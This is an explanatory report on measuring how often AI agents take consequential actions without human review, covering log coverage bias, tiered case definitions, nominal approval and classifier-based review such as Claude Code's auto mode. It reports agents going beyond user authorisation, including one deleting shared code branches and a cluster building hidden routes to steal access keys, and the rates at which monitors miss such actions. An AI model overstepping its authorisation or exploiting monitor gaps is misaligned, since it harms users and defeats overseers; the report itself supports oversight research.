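# Estimating how often AI agents act unsupervised in high-stakes settings

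## The question and the statistical ideas it needs

AI agents are AI systems that can use tools to take actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments. Companies and individuals use them to write software, answer customers, edit records and pay bills. Some of these actions have serious consequences or are hard to undo, and sometimes no person checks them before they take effect. What share of AI agents' actions is both consequential and unchecked, and is that share rising?

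Nobody has a reliable estimate of how often AI agents act unsupervised in high-stakes settings. The companies that serve the models have records of many agent actions, but each company sees only its own customers' activity, and how much it sees depends on what those customers bought and on what terms. Epidemiologists have a similar problem when they try to estimate how common a disease is from the records of only certain clinics.

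The answer also depends on what counts as an agent. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and measures, includes a scale on which only fully autonomous AI is an "agent", while less independent systems are tools, consultants, collaborators or experts. On that scale, nearly all agent activity would be unsupervised by definition. Anthropic, the AI company that develops the Claude models, needed a definition it could apply to its own records. Its *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent as an AI system with tools that let it take actions. This broader definition does not specify how closely a person watches the agent, so that has to be measured.

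### An agent that pays invoices

Suppose a small firm sets up an agent to handle bills from its suppliers. When a supplier emails an invoice, the agent opens the mailbox, extracts the amount and due date from the attachment, looks up the supplier in the firm's accounts, checks for duplicates, drafts a bill and sends the payment. Each of these six steps is a tool call, which is one use of one tool and the smallest unit in most logs. Together they form a session, a connected run of tool calls made to complete one request. A deployment is one agent that one firm has set up for a continuing purpose, here handling supplier bills.

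Before the payment goes out, the software may show an approval prompt, which holds the action until a person says yes or no. The firm can switch the prompt off by choosing auto-approve, a setting that lets the agent act without asking for approval each time. Throughout, the software may send the company that makes it telemetry, which is usage data that a product or service records automatically, such as which tool ran, when, and whether it failed.

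Now suppose the firm receives 400 invoices a month, 300 of them for $1,000 or less, and its agent asks for approval only above that amount. If every payment counts as consequential, the unchecked payments make up 300 of 2,400 tool calls, or 12.5%. They occur in 300 of 400 sessions, or 75%, and in the firm's only deployment, or 100%. All three figures are correct, so an estimate can't be interpreted without knowing its unit. The choice of unit also determines which deployments dominate the result. Anthropic notes that in its own sample of tool calls, a deployment that makes long series of calls, such as repeated edits to code files, weighs more than one that reaches its goal in a few.

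Real invoice products differ in when a person is involved. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, that agent only creates drafts, and a person must approve a draft before it becomes a purchase invoice. Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* says that a supervisor "can" review the suggested details, depending on the agent's configuration and its confidence, and that Microsoft intends to make some steps optional in time. Ramp, a finance-software company, offers a product that pays eligible invoices with no manual step. It creates a virtual card for the exact amount, enters the card details in the supplier's payment portal on the due date and matches the transaction to the bill. But a bill that Ramp's software creates automatically goes through whatever approval steps the customer has configured. A log of the payment alone would therefore show an agent spending money with nobody present,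 although a person may have approved the bill earlier.

### Who needs the number, and why incident counts do not supply it

Regulators need to know what share of agent actions is unsupervised because rules about human oversight assume some idea of how much there is. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that people cannot approve every action when agents carry out long, complex sequences of them. It recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. If developers follow that advice, the unsupervised share will rise by design, and regulators will want to know how fast and for which actions. Insurers who cover losses from agents need the loss per action and the number of actions to set a premium. Safety researchers can use the share to judge how far a fault in a model could spread before a person caught it. Providers,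 the companies that serve a model or an agent product and can log its use, need the share to choose default settings and decide where to monitor.

Testing what agents can do is no substitute for measuring how often they act unsupervised, because a weak agent may run unattended for months while a very capable one is closely supervised. *Defining AI Agents* distinguishes autonomy, the degree to which an agent acts without its user's involvement, from capability, its performance on benchmarks. It observes that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks.

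Journalists and public databases already collect counts of incidents, but a count has no denominator. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count mixes how readily people notice and report incidents, how much people use the systems, and how often each use does harm. As an example, they used public figures to estimate roughly how many conversations US users had with chatbots in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and in how many of these the chatbot encouraged such thoughts or failed to discourage them. The bad responses rose by two thirds, from about 2.4 million in 2024 to 4 million in 2025. But the conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to a third. Someone who had only the counts of bad responses would wrongly conclude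 that chatbots had become more dangerous per use.

Road safety has had the same problem. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) began publishing crash reports for automated vehicles in 2022, it warned that one company might report more crashes than another simply because it ran more vehicles for many more miles. Manufacturers had the vehicle and mileage figures, but NHTSA did not receive them. In 2026 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by insurers, was still urging NHTSA to require standard reporting of miles travelled.

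Incident records also miss unsupervised actions that go well. An unchecked payment of the right amount to the right supplier produces no incident, so even a complete list of incidents would leave out most unsupervised actions.

### Prevalence, incidence, coverage and error

The target population is the full set of things the estimate is meant to describe, for example every tool call that agents made for organisations in one country in November 2026. Prevalence is the share of that population that meets the definition of a case in the stated period. Incidence is the rate at which new cases arise. If 1,000 deployments are running at the start of a month and 200 of them have approval prompts switched off, the prevalence of switched-off prompts is 20%. If prompts are switched off in 40 of the other 800 during the month, the incidence is 5% a month. Incidence gives earlier warning of a trend than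 prevalence does.

A source can also be good for measuring the level, which is the prevalence at a given time, but bad for measuring the trend, which is how the prevalence changes, or the reverse. If a log always shows half the true share, every level is wrong, but a rise from 10% one year to 15% the next still correctly shows that the share grew by half. Mengesha and colleagues rely on this when they argue that stable biases cancel in comparisons over time. The comparison can mislead if the bias changes, for example because the mix of users shifts. Suppose beginners leave 10% of their sessions unsupervised and experienced users 40%. A log with equal numbers of sessions from each group shows 25%. If newcomers raise the beginners' share of sessions to 80%, the log shows 16%, and the unsupervised share appears to have dropped although nobody has changed their habits. Such shifts can be quick.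 The user base of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, doubled between January and mid-February 2026.

Coverage is the share of the target population that a data source includes. For most AI data, nobody can say what that share is. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) object that platform logs capture only active users and come with no population denominator. They compare studying AI's health effects from such logs to studying smoking from data on people who buy cigarettes.

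Random error is the chance variation between samples drawn in the same way, and it shrinks as the samples grow. Systematic error comes from how the data arise, and it stays the same size no matter how many records there are.

### Why a larger log does not come closer to the truth

Suppose a target population has 100,000 sessions. A product whose maker keeps logs handles 40,000 of them, and 10% of those are unsupervised. The other 60,000 leave no usable record, and 30% of those are unsupervised. The population therefore has 4,000 + 18,000 = 22,000 unsupervised sessions, so the true share is 22%. An analyst can draw samples of various sizes from the log or, with more effort, a small random sample from the whole population.

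| Sample | Typical estimate | Range in 95 of 100 draws |
|---|---|---|
| 100 sessions from the log | 10% | 4% to 16% |
| 1,000 sessions from the log | 10% | 8% to 12% |
| All 40,000 sessions in the log | 10% | exactly 10% |
| 100 random sessions from the whole population | 22% | 14% to 30% |

More records from the log narrow the range, but the range stays centered near 10%. Even the complete log, which has no random error, is off by 12 percentage points, while the random sample of 100 is usually within 4 or 5 points of the truth. The large log is in one respect more dangerous, because its precision makes people more likely to trust it. The size of its error depends on how strongly presence in the log is associated with lack of supervision. Statisticians can write this relation as a formula, but the error can't be worked out from the number of records in the log.

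### The choices that put a user into a log

No provider's users are a random sample. A session reaches a research dataset only after somebody has made a series of choices, each of which can be related to how much the user supervises the agent.

The choice of provider affects which agents a dataset covers. Anthropic can analyse only its own traffic, and cautions that agents built on other models may show different patterns of use and risk. Users can also run a freely downloadable model on their own machines, and then no provider has a log. Such a user may be a firm with strict rules about its data, and probably about sign-off too, or a hobbyist who wants to save money and checks none of the agent's actions.

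What a developer can observe also depends on the product. Anthropic can link requests into whole sessions in Claude Code, but it has no reliable way to do this for its API, the interface through which customers connect their own software to the model. It may therefore see a payment but miss the review that followed in the customer's system. Other measures count users. Young (2026), in *Adoption Telemetry*, describes a Microsoft dashboard that counts someone as an active user of its Copilot assistant after one intentional action within 28 days. An agent that starts work whenever an email arrives requires no such action, so this measure can miss the kind of agent most likely to run unwatched.

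Even within one provider's products, usage data depend on which plans they cover. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) covers the ChatGPT plans that individuals usually manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so the company says that business and technical uses are probably underrepresented. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) covers ChatGPT Enterprise but not personal accounts or the API. Among US public companies, those that adopt ChatGPT Enterprise are larger and spend more on research than those that don't. Company size affects supervision because a large company is more likely to have a security department that decides what an agent may do alone. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of Codex, also suggests that adoption in organisations may depend on permissions and security requirements.

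Data-retention terms determine whether any content is kept. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, the company by default keeps no prompts or outputs from its API, except for certain models, including Claude Fable 5.2, which require 30 days' retention. Customers can also arrange zero data retention, under which Anthropic stores no prompts or responses after returning the answer. AWS's *Data retention* explains that customers who use Claude through Amazon's cloud service Bedrock can choose a mode in which Amazon neither stores the data nor shares it with the model provider. Hospitals, banks and law firms have especially strong reasons to ask for such terms, and their agents handle patient records, money and confidential files. The retained data may therefore cover the highest-stakes settings least. Coverage may also shrink, since Willing (2026) reports in *OpenAI Wants Enterprises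 to Trust Its Frontier Models With Sensitive Customer Data* that OpenAI is previewing a system that lets it support zero retention for its most advanced models.

The agent's own settings come next. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code's usage metrics are on by default for customers who connect through Anthropic's API and normally off for those who connect through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. Any user can turn them off. An engineer setting up an agent to run overnight on a server may well disable both telemetry and approval prompts.

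The last factor is consent. Claude Code sometimes asks at the end of a short survey whether Anthropic may look at the session transcript, and Anthropic uploads nothing through this survey unless the user selects yes. When nobody is at the keyboard, the question goes unanswered. Business customers make a similar choice for their whole organisation. OpenAI excludes them from data sharing unless they explicitly opt in.

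Small differences at each of these six steps compound quickly. Suppose 20% of all sessions are unsupervised, and at every step a supervised session has a 75% chance of staying in the data and an unsupervised one has a 60% chance. After six steps, the dataset holds about 15% of all sessions, and only 6% of those are unsupervised. If the two chances were swapped, the unsupervised share in the data would be 49%. An analyst with only the log cannot tell which case occurred.

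## Defining unsupervised and high-stakes so that they can be counted

Even with a complete log, counting unsupervised high-stakes actions requires first deciding which actions qualify. Epidemiologists decide which illnesses to count by using a case definition, a written rule that every clinic applies in the same way. The rule usually has tiers because good evidence is often missing. In an outbreak, a suspected case may need only the typical symptoms, a probable case may also need contact with a known patient, and a confirmed case needs a positive laboratory test.

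An agent's action counts if it had a real effect, the effect was serious or hard to undo, and no person reviewed the action in time to stop it. Few logs hold good evidence on all three conditions, so tiers are useful here too.

| Tier | What the evidence must show | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected | The agent called a tool that can have serious or hard-to-reverse effects, and the log has no record of a person approving the call | Tool names and permission records |
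| Probable | The contents of the call point to a real target and a serious effect, and the settings and the rest of the session suggest that nobody was in a position to stop it | Full session records, including what the agent sent to each tool |
| Confirmed | The effect took place, and no person reviewed the action first | Records of the bank, hospital or other system that the agent acted on, and the organisation's own approval records |

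If the definition treats every payment as high-stakes, the firm whose agent pays 300 small invoices a month without asking has 300 suspected cases, based on the tool names alone. If the session records show that 20 of the payments went to a test account, 280 probable cases remain. That number falls to 200 confirmed cases if the firm's accounting system shows that a manager had already approved 80 of those bills. An estimate should state its tier, since one provider's suspected cases can't be compared with another's confirmed ones. A provider can rarely confirm a case alone, because the last piece of evidence is usually in a customer's system.

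### Kinds of supervision

People supervise agents in several ways, which leave different traces.

| Kind of supervision | Typical trace | Is the action supervised? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | A prompt and a person's answer | Yes |
| Live monitoring with power to interrupt | An interruption, if one happens | Yes, if the person could have stopped the action in time |
| Review before the effects become final | A person's approval, often in another system | Yes |
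| Later audit | A review dated after the effect | No |
| Automated review by another model | The model's decision to allow or block | No, but worth reporting separately |
| None | No trace | No |

Live monitoring is the hardest of these to detect. An interruption is good evidence that someone was watching, but a user may also watch a whole session and see no reason to step in. Anthropic found that experienced Claude Code users approve more actions automatically than new users do and also interrupt more often, so a user who has turned off approval prompts may still be watching.

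Many agent actions with no human input in the log are not watched by anyone. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced software developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely monitored their agents in real time, and the paper suggests that this was partly because they gave the agents small tasks that finished quickly. A log with no human input is therefore weak evidence of supervision, and it is reasonable to class such an action as suspected unsupervised. Evidence that nobody was there can raise it to probable. For example, Claude Code has a mode for running from scripts that gives it no way to ask a person anything.

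The same developers also did much of their oversight before the agent started work. They wrote standing instructions, listed commands the agent must never run, and worked out plans with it. These precautions lower the risk, but they don't mean a person reviewed a particular action.

Measures based on an agent's design have a similar limit. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) sorts agents into five levels by how far their developers designed them to act without the user. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy*, by Stein, Cihon and colleagues, scores the code that runs an agent for its impact and oversight. Either method can identify deployments that allow unsupervised action, but how often it happens also depends on what users do.

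### When approval is only nominal

By default, Claude Code asks its user before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of these prompts, and people who see many of them stop paying close attention to what they approve.

The 93% figure alone can't show how careful users are. Suppose users see 1,000 prompts, and 60 of them are for actions that should be refused. Careful users might refuse those 60 and another 10 out of caution. Users who refuse 70 at random, without reading, would stop only about 4 of the 60. Both groups accept 93% of prompts. To tell the groups apart, an analyst would need to know which refusals were correct.

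Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that having an overseer does not make oversight reliable, and that long use of automated systems erodes the skills an overseer needs. Passi and Singh, drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, argue in *The Oversight Fallacy* that oversight is effective only if overseers know the system well enough, observe enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it and intervene in time. On this view, a pause button provides only nominal oversight if the user can't tell when to press it.

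Interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues show how much developers' reviews of an agent's work can differ. Some developers judged the work by the agent's plan and assumed that the agent had followed it. Others relied on passing tests or skimmed the changes. One developer reviewed every line of a feature, thought the lines "looked legit", and shipped it, though they had not known the programming language a month earlier. Another read and approved every line because colleagues would depend on their knowing exactly how the code worked. A log would show a completed review for both of these developers.

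The case definition should count nominal approval as supervision, because a log can show that a person had a chance to stop an action but seldom whether they understood the action. A figure based on this definition will understate how many actions lack effective supervision, and anyone reporting it should say so.

Timing can help distinguish some nominal approvals from real ones. When an organisation turns on detailed tracing, Anthropic's Claude Code records the time spent waiting for a permission decision separately from the time spent carrying out the action. A person who approves a 300-line change within a second can't have read it after the prompt appeared. A ten-minute wait is harder to interpret, since the user may have been studying the change or away from the computer. The number of very fast approvals is therefore a rough minimum for the number of nominal ones.

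A further possibility is to record what became of the agent's work, which Young calls disposition telemetry. Young proposes five outcomes:

- the agent finished without review;
- a person reviewed and accepted the work;
- a person overrode it;
- the agent passed the task to a person, as designed;
- the agent or user abandoned the task.

If more and more work finishes without review, people may be neglecting to check it. But the same pattern is healthy in a system designed to run alone, so the analyst has to know what the designers intended. A person who clicks "accept" without looking would also go undetected, because that work would be counted as reviewed under the five outcomes.

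Young has specified this scheme but not built it. Recognising an override means linking a person's later action to the agent's earlier output, and many production systems don't record that link. Young also found no published base rates for these outcomes in agent use.

### When another model gives the approval

Auto-approved actions are now sometimes checked. Claude Code still has a setting that disables all permission prompts, but its newer "auto mode" removes most prompts by having a second AI model make many of the decisions.

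According to Anthropic, the software lets the agent read and search files freely, and edit files inside the project folder. It sends other actions, such as shell commands, web requests and the creation of sub-agents, to a classifier. The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, it reviews the action again with longer reasoning. It sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to a bad decision.

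In a test on 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the full system blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user authorised. With so few examples, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%, and that range assumes the 52 were a random sample. Anthropic had instead selected them from sessions where someone noticed a problem. The company warns that auto mode does not replace careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure.

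Cursor, which makes a competing coding tool, has a similar system called Auto-review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, report that its classifier blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews. When an action is blocked, the agent usually tries something safer, and only about 7% of chats using Auto-review interrupt the user at all. Auto-review is now the default for new users.

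Such modes can break a time series. Suppose users run 400 of 1,000 sessions a month with all prompts off. The maker then introduces automated review, and 300 of the 400 sessions move to it. An analyst who counts only the old setting will report that auto-approve fell from 40% of sessions to 10%, even though people approve almost exactly as few actions as before. Counting both settings would show no change.

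A new default that starts new users in the automated mode makes human approval rarer, even though existing users haven't changed their habits.

To avoid confusing the two, logs should record who or what approved each action. Anthropic's documentation of Claude Code's logs lists six values for the source of a decision: the configuration, a hook (a script that runs automatically at a set point), and four kinds of user choice. There is no value for a reviewing model. Claude Code logs auto mode's denials as a separate event, but if it logs the classifier's approvals under one of the six values, an analyst can't distinguish them from other approvals with that value.

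Standing permissions cause a related problem, because when a user tells the software always to allow a command, they approve the first use but nobody reviews the later ones. The log should therefore distinguish at least four cases: a person decided on that action, a standing rule allowed it, a model decided, or there was no check at all. When a product changes its modes, the analyst can apply both the old and the new definition to the same months to see how much of a jump in the count comes from the change in definition.

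### Measuring the stakes

Actions differ in how easily someone can undo them, how much harm a mistake would do, and who would bear that harm. Reversibility alone is a poor guide to the stakes. Anthropic gives sending an email to a customer as an example of an irreversible action, yet most mistaken emails do little damage. A firm may be able to recover a $50,000 payment sent to the wrong supplier, but most firms would still consider it a significant mistake.

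Analysts can count an action as high-stakes if a mistake would seriously harm someone, or would cause more than trivial harm that nobody could practically undo. They should judge the harm a plausible mistake would cause rather than what actually happened, because most high-stakes actions turn out well. They should also record who would be harmed. A hobbyist who lets an agent work on their own files has accepted the risk that it may delete them, but a patient or a supplier may not know that an agent is involved. People also have less reason to check an agent when its mistakes would harm others.

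One way to apply such a rule at scale is to rate each tool by the occupation it serves. O\*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, includes a measure called "consequence of error". Workers rate how serious the result would usually be if they made a mistake that was "not easily correctable", according to the question as reproduced in Singulariki's *Consequence of Error*. Ratings cover 894 occupations and average 3.03 on a five-point scale. An analyst could, for example, give a tool for reading medical scans the score for radiology.

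*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) applies this approach to publicly available agent tools, but uses a different question, about the results a worker's decisions usually have on other people or on the employer's image, reputation or finances. O\*NET lists the two measures separately, and they could rank the same tool differently.

Both measures rate jobs, but the case definition requires ratings of actions. As Stein notes, tools in high-stakes occupations typically support the less consequential parts of the work. Medical tools, for example, process images but don't authorise prescriptions. A job's rating can therefore overstate the stakes of an action. It can also understate them, since a systems administrator's routine work includes harmless checks as well as commands that could erase a company's main database. Workers answering the consequence-of-error question are also told to assume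 that the mistake is hard to correct, so their answers can't show which mistakes are. Occupational scores may help an analyst choose which tools to examine first, but they can't establish that an action was high-stakes.

Rules written for individual actions come closer. Auto mode has more than twenty default rules for what to block. They cover destroying data or sending it outside the organisation, weakening security, trusting unknown sources, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. Anthropic instructs the classifier to judge an action's real effect, whatever the command looks like, and that often requires more information than the command contains. Gomes and McPeak point out that running a script may be safe or unsafe depending on what is in the file, so Cursor lets its classifier open the file. Tool names without contents can therefore place an action only in the suspected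 tier. These rules are for software work, and a hospital or a bank would need its own.

### Choosing what to count

Suppose a company deploys two agents. In one week, a coding agent makes 990 tool calls, all supervised, and a payment agent makes 10, all unsupervised. Unsupervised action then occurs in 1% of calls but 50% of deployments, so its prevalence depends on the unit counted. Suppose also that all 10 of the payment agent's calls are high-stakes, as are 40 of the coding agent's, such as releases to a live website. Then 10 of the 50 high-stakes calls, or 20%, are unsupervised.

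The 20% figure is the most useful for judging oversight, because thousands of harmless file reads can't dilute it. The share of deployments shows how many organisations or users are exposed at all, but it depends on how heavily each deployment is used. If each call independently has a 0.1% chance of being a case, a deployment that makes 100 calls in a month has about a 10% chance of at least one case, while one that makes 1,000 calls has a 63% chance. Deployments could therefore seem to become less supervised merely because people use them more, so the estimate needs a fixed period and should be reported with the number of calls.

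A single tool call can run a script that deletes a thousand files, while one payment may take several calls, so it is better to count high-stakes actions by their distinct outside effects, such as one payment sent or one patient's record changed. This requires linking the calls that led to each effect. Claude Code's detailed traces allow this because they place a sub-agent's calls under the call that started it. Where a provider can't link requests, as on Anthropic's API, the analyst has to count calls and state that some effects may be counted more than once.

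### Four hard cases

A trade in a market simulator puts nobody's money at risk, so it does not count as a case, but it may look exactly like a real order in a log. Anthropic cannot tell whether the trades its models order through the API are executed, and it believes that many of the apparent data thefts in its records are tests. If the call contains the address of a known test service, the analyst can exclude the trade. Otherwise it remains a suspected case until a broker's record shows whether it was real.

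Suppose next that an agent drafts an email that a person reviews later. If the email can't be sent until someone releases it, the action is supervised, even if the agent's log doesn't record the release. If the software instead sends the draft automatically after an hour unless someone objects, the email is unsupervised if nobody had a chance to check it within that hour. A review the next morning counts only as an audit. Whether the email is also high-stakes depends on what it says and who receives it.

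Whether an action can be undone depends on how soon someone corrects it, as changes to hospital records show. If an agent wrongly deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record at nine in the morning and a nurse restores it at five, a doctor may have prescribed penicillin in between. The deletion counts as an unsupervised, high-stakes action unless the system holds such changes until someone reviews them. Using the same tool to fix a spelling mistake in the patient's address would probably not be high-stakes, even if the nurse checked it just as late.

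Finally, one agent may approve the work of another. In Claude Code, a sub-agent receives the main agent's instruction where a person's message would appear, so its tasks look fully authorised. Anthropic therefore has its classifier check the task when the main agent hands it over. Under the case definition, an agent's approval counts as automated review, and the sub-agent's action is unsupervised unless a person also approved it.

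A person's approval of the overall task makes an action supervised only if the approval covers that action. In one incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of work in a code project), and the agent deleted branches on the shared server. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The deletion would have been supervised if the user had approved a plan that listed the shared branches.

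## What providers' usage studies have measured

Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy includes rough measures of supervision and stakes. The company randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls made through its public API and had Claude label each one based on its context, including the customer's standing instructions and the conversation up to that point.

By these labels, 73% of calls had a human in the loop in some way, 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval, and 0.8% were irreversible. A human "in the loop in some way" did not necessarily review the action in time to stop it, since someone can steer a conversation without seeing a particular call. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, "no human involved" was nearly always right, but Claude had sometimes labeled a human as involved when none was. The company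 therefore treats its figures for human involvement as upper bounds, which makes 27% a lower bound for calls with nobody involved.

A footnote in the study describes the 80% as an upper bound on calls with direct human oversight, but the main text uses it for calls with any kind of safeguard. If the main text is right, at least 7% of calls (80% minus 73%) had a safeguard but no person involved. Restricted permissions may limit the damage such a call can do, but the call still counts as unsupervised under the case definition.

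Human involvement fell as tasks became more complex, from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical in long tasks, and that complex tasks may come disproportionately from experienced users, who give agents more freedom.

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of all calls, and no other field for more than a few percent. The overall figures are therefore little guide to other fields. If healthcare agents made 1% of the calls and human involvement in those calls fell from 100% to zero, the overall figure would fall by one percentage point.

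### How averages can hide dangerous uses

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means that the action would have no consequences if it went wrong, and 10 means that it could cause substantial harm. The autonomy scale runs from appearing to follow explicit instructions to appearing to operate independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each level so that Claude could consider things the researchers had not anticipated. As a result, the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them, and no particular score is the threshold for "high-stakes".

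Anthropic then grouped similar actions into clusters and averaged the two scores within each. Some of the published clusters are:

| Cluster of actions | Mean risk | Mean autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Building hidden routes for stealing access keys, disguised as ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records for users who request them | 4.4 | 3.2 |
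| Releasing bug fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Routine checks that a system is working | 1.1 | 8.0 |

The autonomy score measures how far an agent chooses its own course, not whether anyone supervises it. An agent that sends $50,000 on explicit instructions would score low even if nobody checked the payment. Human review of every step would not lower the score of an agent that chose its own course.

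Averaging also hides dangerous calls. If 990 calls in a cluster have a risk score of 1 and 10 have a score of 9, the mean is 1.08, and the cluster looks harmless. The mean scores for risk and autonomy also can't show whether the two occur together. Suppose half the calls in one cluster score 9 for risk and 2 for autonomy, and the other half score 2 for risk and 9 for autonomy. In another cluster, half the calls score 9 on both scales and half score 2 on both. Both clusters have a mean of 5.5 on each scale, but only the second contains calls that are both risky and autonomous.

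Anthropic also leaves out clusters with too few distinct tool calls or too few customers. If only one hospital had an agent that adjusted drug doses, that use would not appear as a cluster, however many doses the agent adjusted.

Sampling by call makes small deployments hard to find. If the sample included one call in every hundred, an agent that sent ten very large payments would have less than a 10% chance of appearing in it. Anthropic acknowledges that its reassuring averages can hide the riskiest and most autonomous deployments.

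### What the published percentages imply together

The published totals do not give the share of calls that were irreversible and had no human involved. They do limit it, if one takes the labels at face value. Let N be the share of calls with no human involved, 27%, and I the share that were irreversible, 0.8%. The overlap can't be larger than the smaller of the two shares. It also can't be smaller than N + I − 1, the amount by which the two shares together exceed the whole sample, or below zero:

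max(0, N + I − 1) ≤ overlap ≤ min(N, I)

max(0, 0.27 + 0.008 − 1) = 0 and min(0.27, 0.008) = 0.008

The answer therefore lies between 0% and 0.8% of all calls. Statisticians call these limits Fréchet bounds.

| Assumption | Irreversible calls with no human involved | Share of all calls | Share of irreversible calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| People were involved in every irreversible call | 0 | 0% | 0% |
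| Involvement was unrelated to reversibility | About 2,200 | 0.2% | 27% |
| People were involved in no irreversible call | About 8,000 | 0.8% | 100% |

For a provider that handles a billion tool calls a month, a range of 0% to 0.8% means anywhere from zero to 8 million calls. As a share of irreversible calls, which is more useful for judging oversight, the range is 0% to 100%, so the published totals provide no information about it.

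The true figure is probably above zero. One of Anthropic's clusters, with a mean autonomy score of 7.6, consists of agents that automatically send meeting reminders, and nobody can take back a sent reminder. But not every irreversible action is high-stakes. Because some high-stakes actions are reversible, the share of calls that are both unsupervised and high-stakes could be above 0.8%.

Anthropic labelled the same calls for human involvement and for reversibility, so it could replace this range with one number by counting the calls that have both labels. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) concedes that analyses published by AI labs often answer the labs' own questions, and describes a pilot in which three outside research groups designed studies of aggregate Claude usage and Anthropic collected the data. A group with such access could ask for this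 count.

### Approvals and interruptions in Claude Code

In its February study, Anthropic measured how often Claude Code users let the agent run without any manual approval. Among people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%.

Experience may explain only part of this rise. Anthropic published the study on February 18, 2026, so anyone in this group with 750 sessions had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to switch off approvals from the start. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some newcomers may not have changed the setting yet.

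Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among more experienced users. A turn runs from when the agent starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is stopped by the user. The increase fits the idea that experienced users keep watching after they switch off approvals, but the 9% covers all their turns, including those outside auto-approved sessions. If 40% of their turns were in auto-approved sessions, the interruption rate in those sessions could be anywhere from zero to 22.5%.

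Many interruptions also have little to do with preventing harm. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections in 32%, stepped in because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17%, and had enough help to continue alone in 7%.

The agent can also involve a person by stopping to ask a question. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often as it did on the simplest tasks. Requests for approval or confirmation before acting made up 11% of its stops.

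The study's best-known trend is that the agent's longest turns, the stretches it works before stopping, grew longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, the length that only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It fell somewhat after mid-January, which Anthropic thinks may be partly because the user base doubled and people returned from hobby projects to more limited work tasks. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds throughout. Turn length is weak evidence about supervision, because someone may watch a 45-minute turn from start to finish, and a few seconds is long enough for an agent to delete a database.

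Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a quarter of interactive sessions begin with permission prompts bypassed. This newer figure can't be compared directly with the February figures because it pools users of all experience levels and counts only the mode in which a session begins.

The unsupervised share is larger than that quarter because of standing permissions. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run certain shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed every command. Another 43% had rules for programs such as Python, which Anthropic considers essentially equivalent to allowing every command, because an agent that may run any Python script can do almost anything. A session under such a rule may still show some prompts, so an analyst who looks only for bypassed prompts would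 miss it.

People also scrutinise some requests much more than others. They approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents before starting work. In an experiment that Anthropic commissioned, 1,053 paid testers each saw one clearly dangerous command among their prompts, and only 13.6% refused it. The testers had less to lose in a test environment than they would with their own code, so the result may exaggerate how careless ordinary users are.

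For the same announcement, Anthropic graded sessions from May and June 2026 on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. These grades come closer than the February totals to measuring stakes and human direction together. Among manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of auto mode sessions. These percentages can't be applied to ordinary sessions because Anthropic graded only sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, from accounts that had agreed to the use of their data.

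On August 14, 2026, Anthropic began making auto mode the default for new sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. The earlier approval figures come from a period when the product asked a person first by default, so they are a poor guide to what has happened since.

### Longer tasks and more agents at once

OpenAI's study of Codex, *The Shift to Agentic AI*, compares people with individual accounts, people with organisational accounts, and OpenAI's own workers. Over 28 days in mid-2026, fewer than 1% of active individual users and 17.3% of organisational users used Codex, while almost all active OpenAI workers used it every week. OpenAI's workers are an extreme case because they know the models well and have no usage limits.

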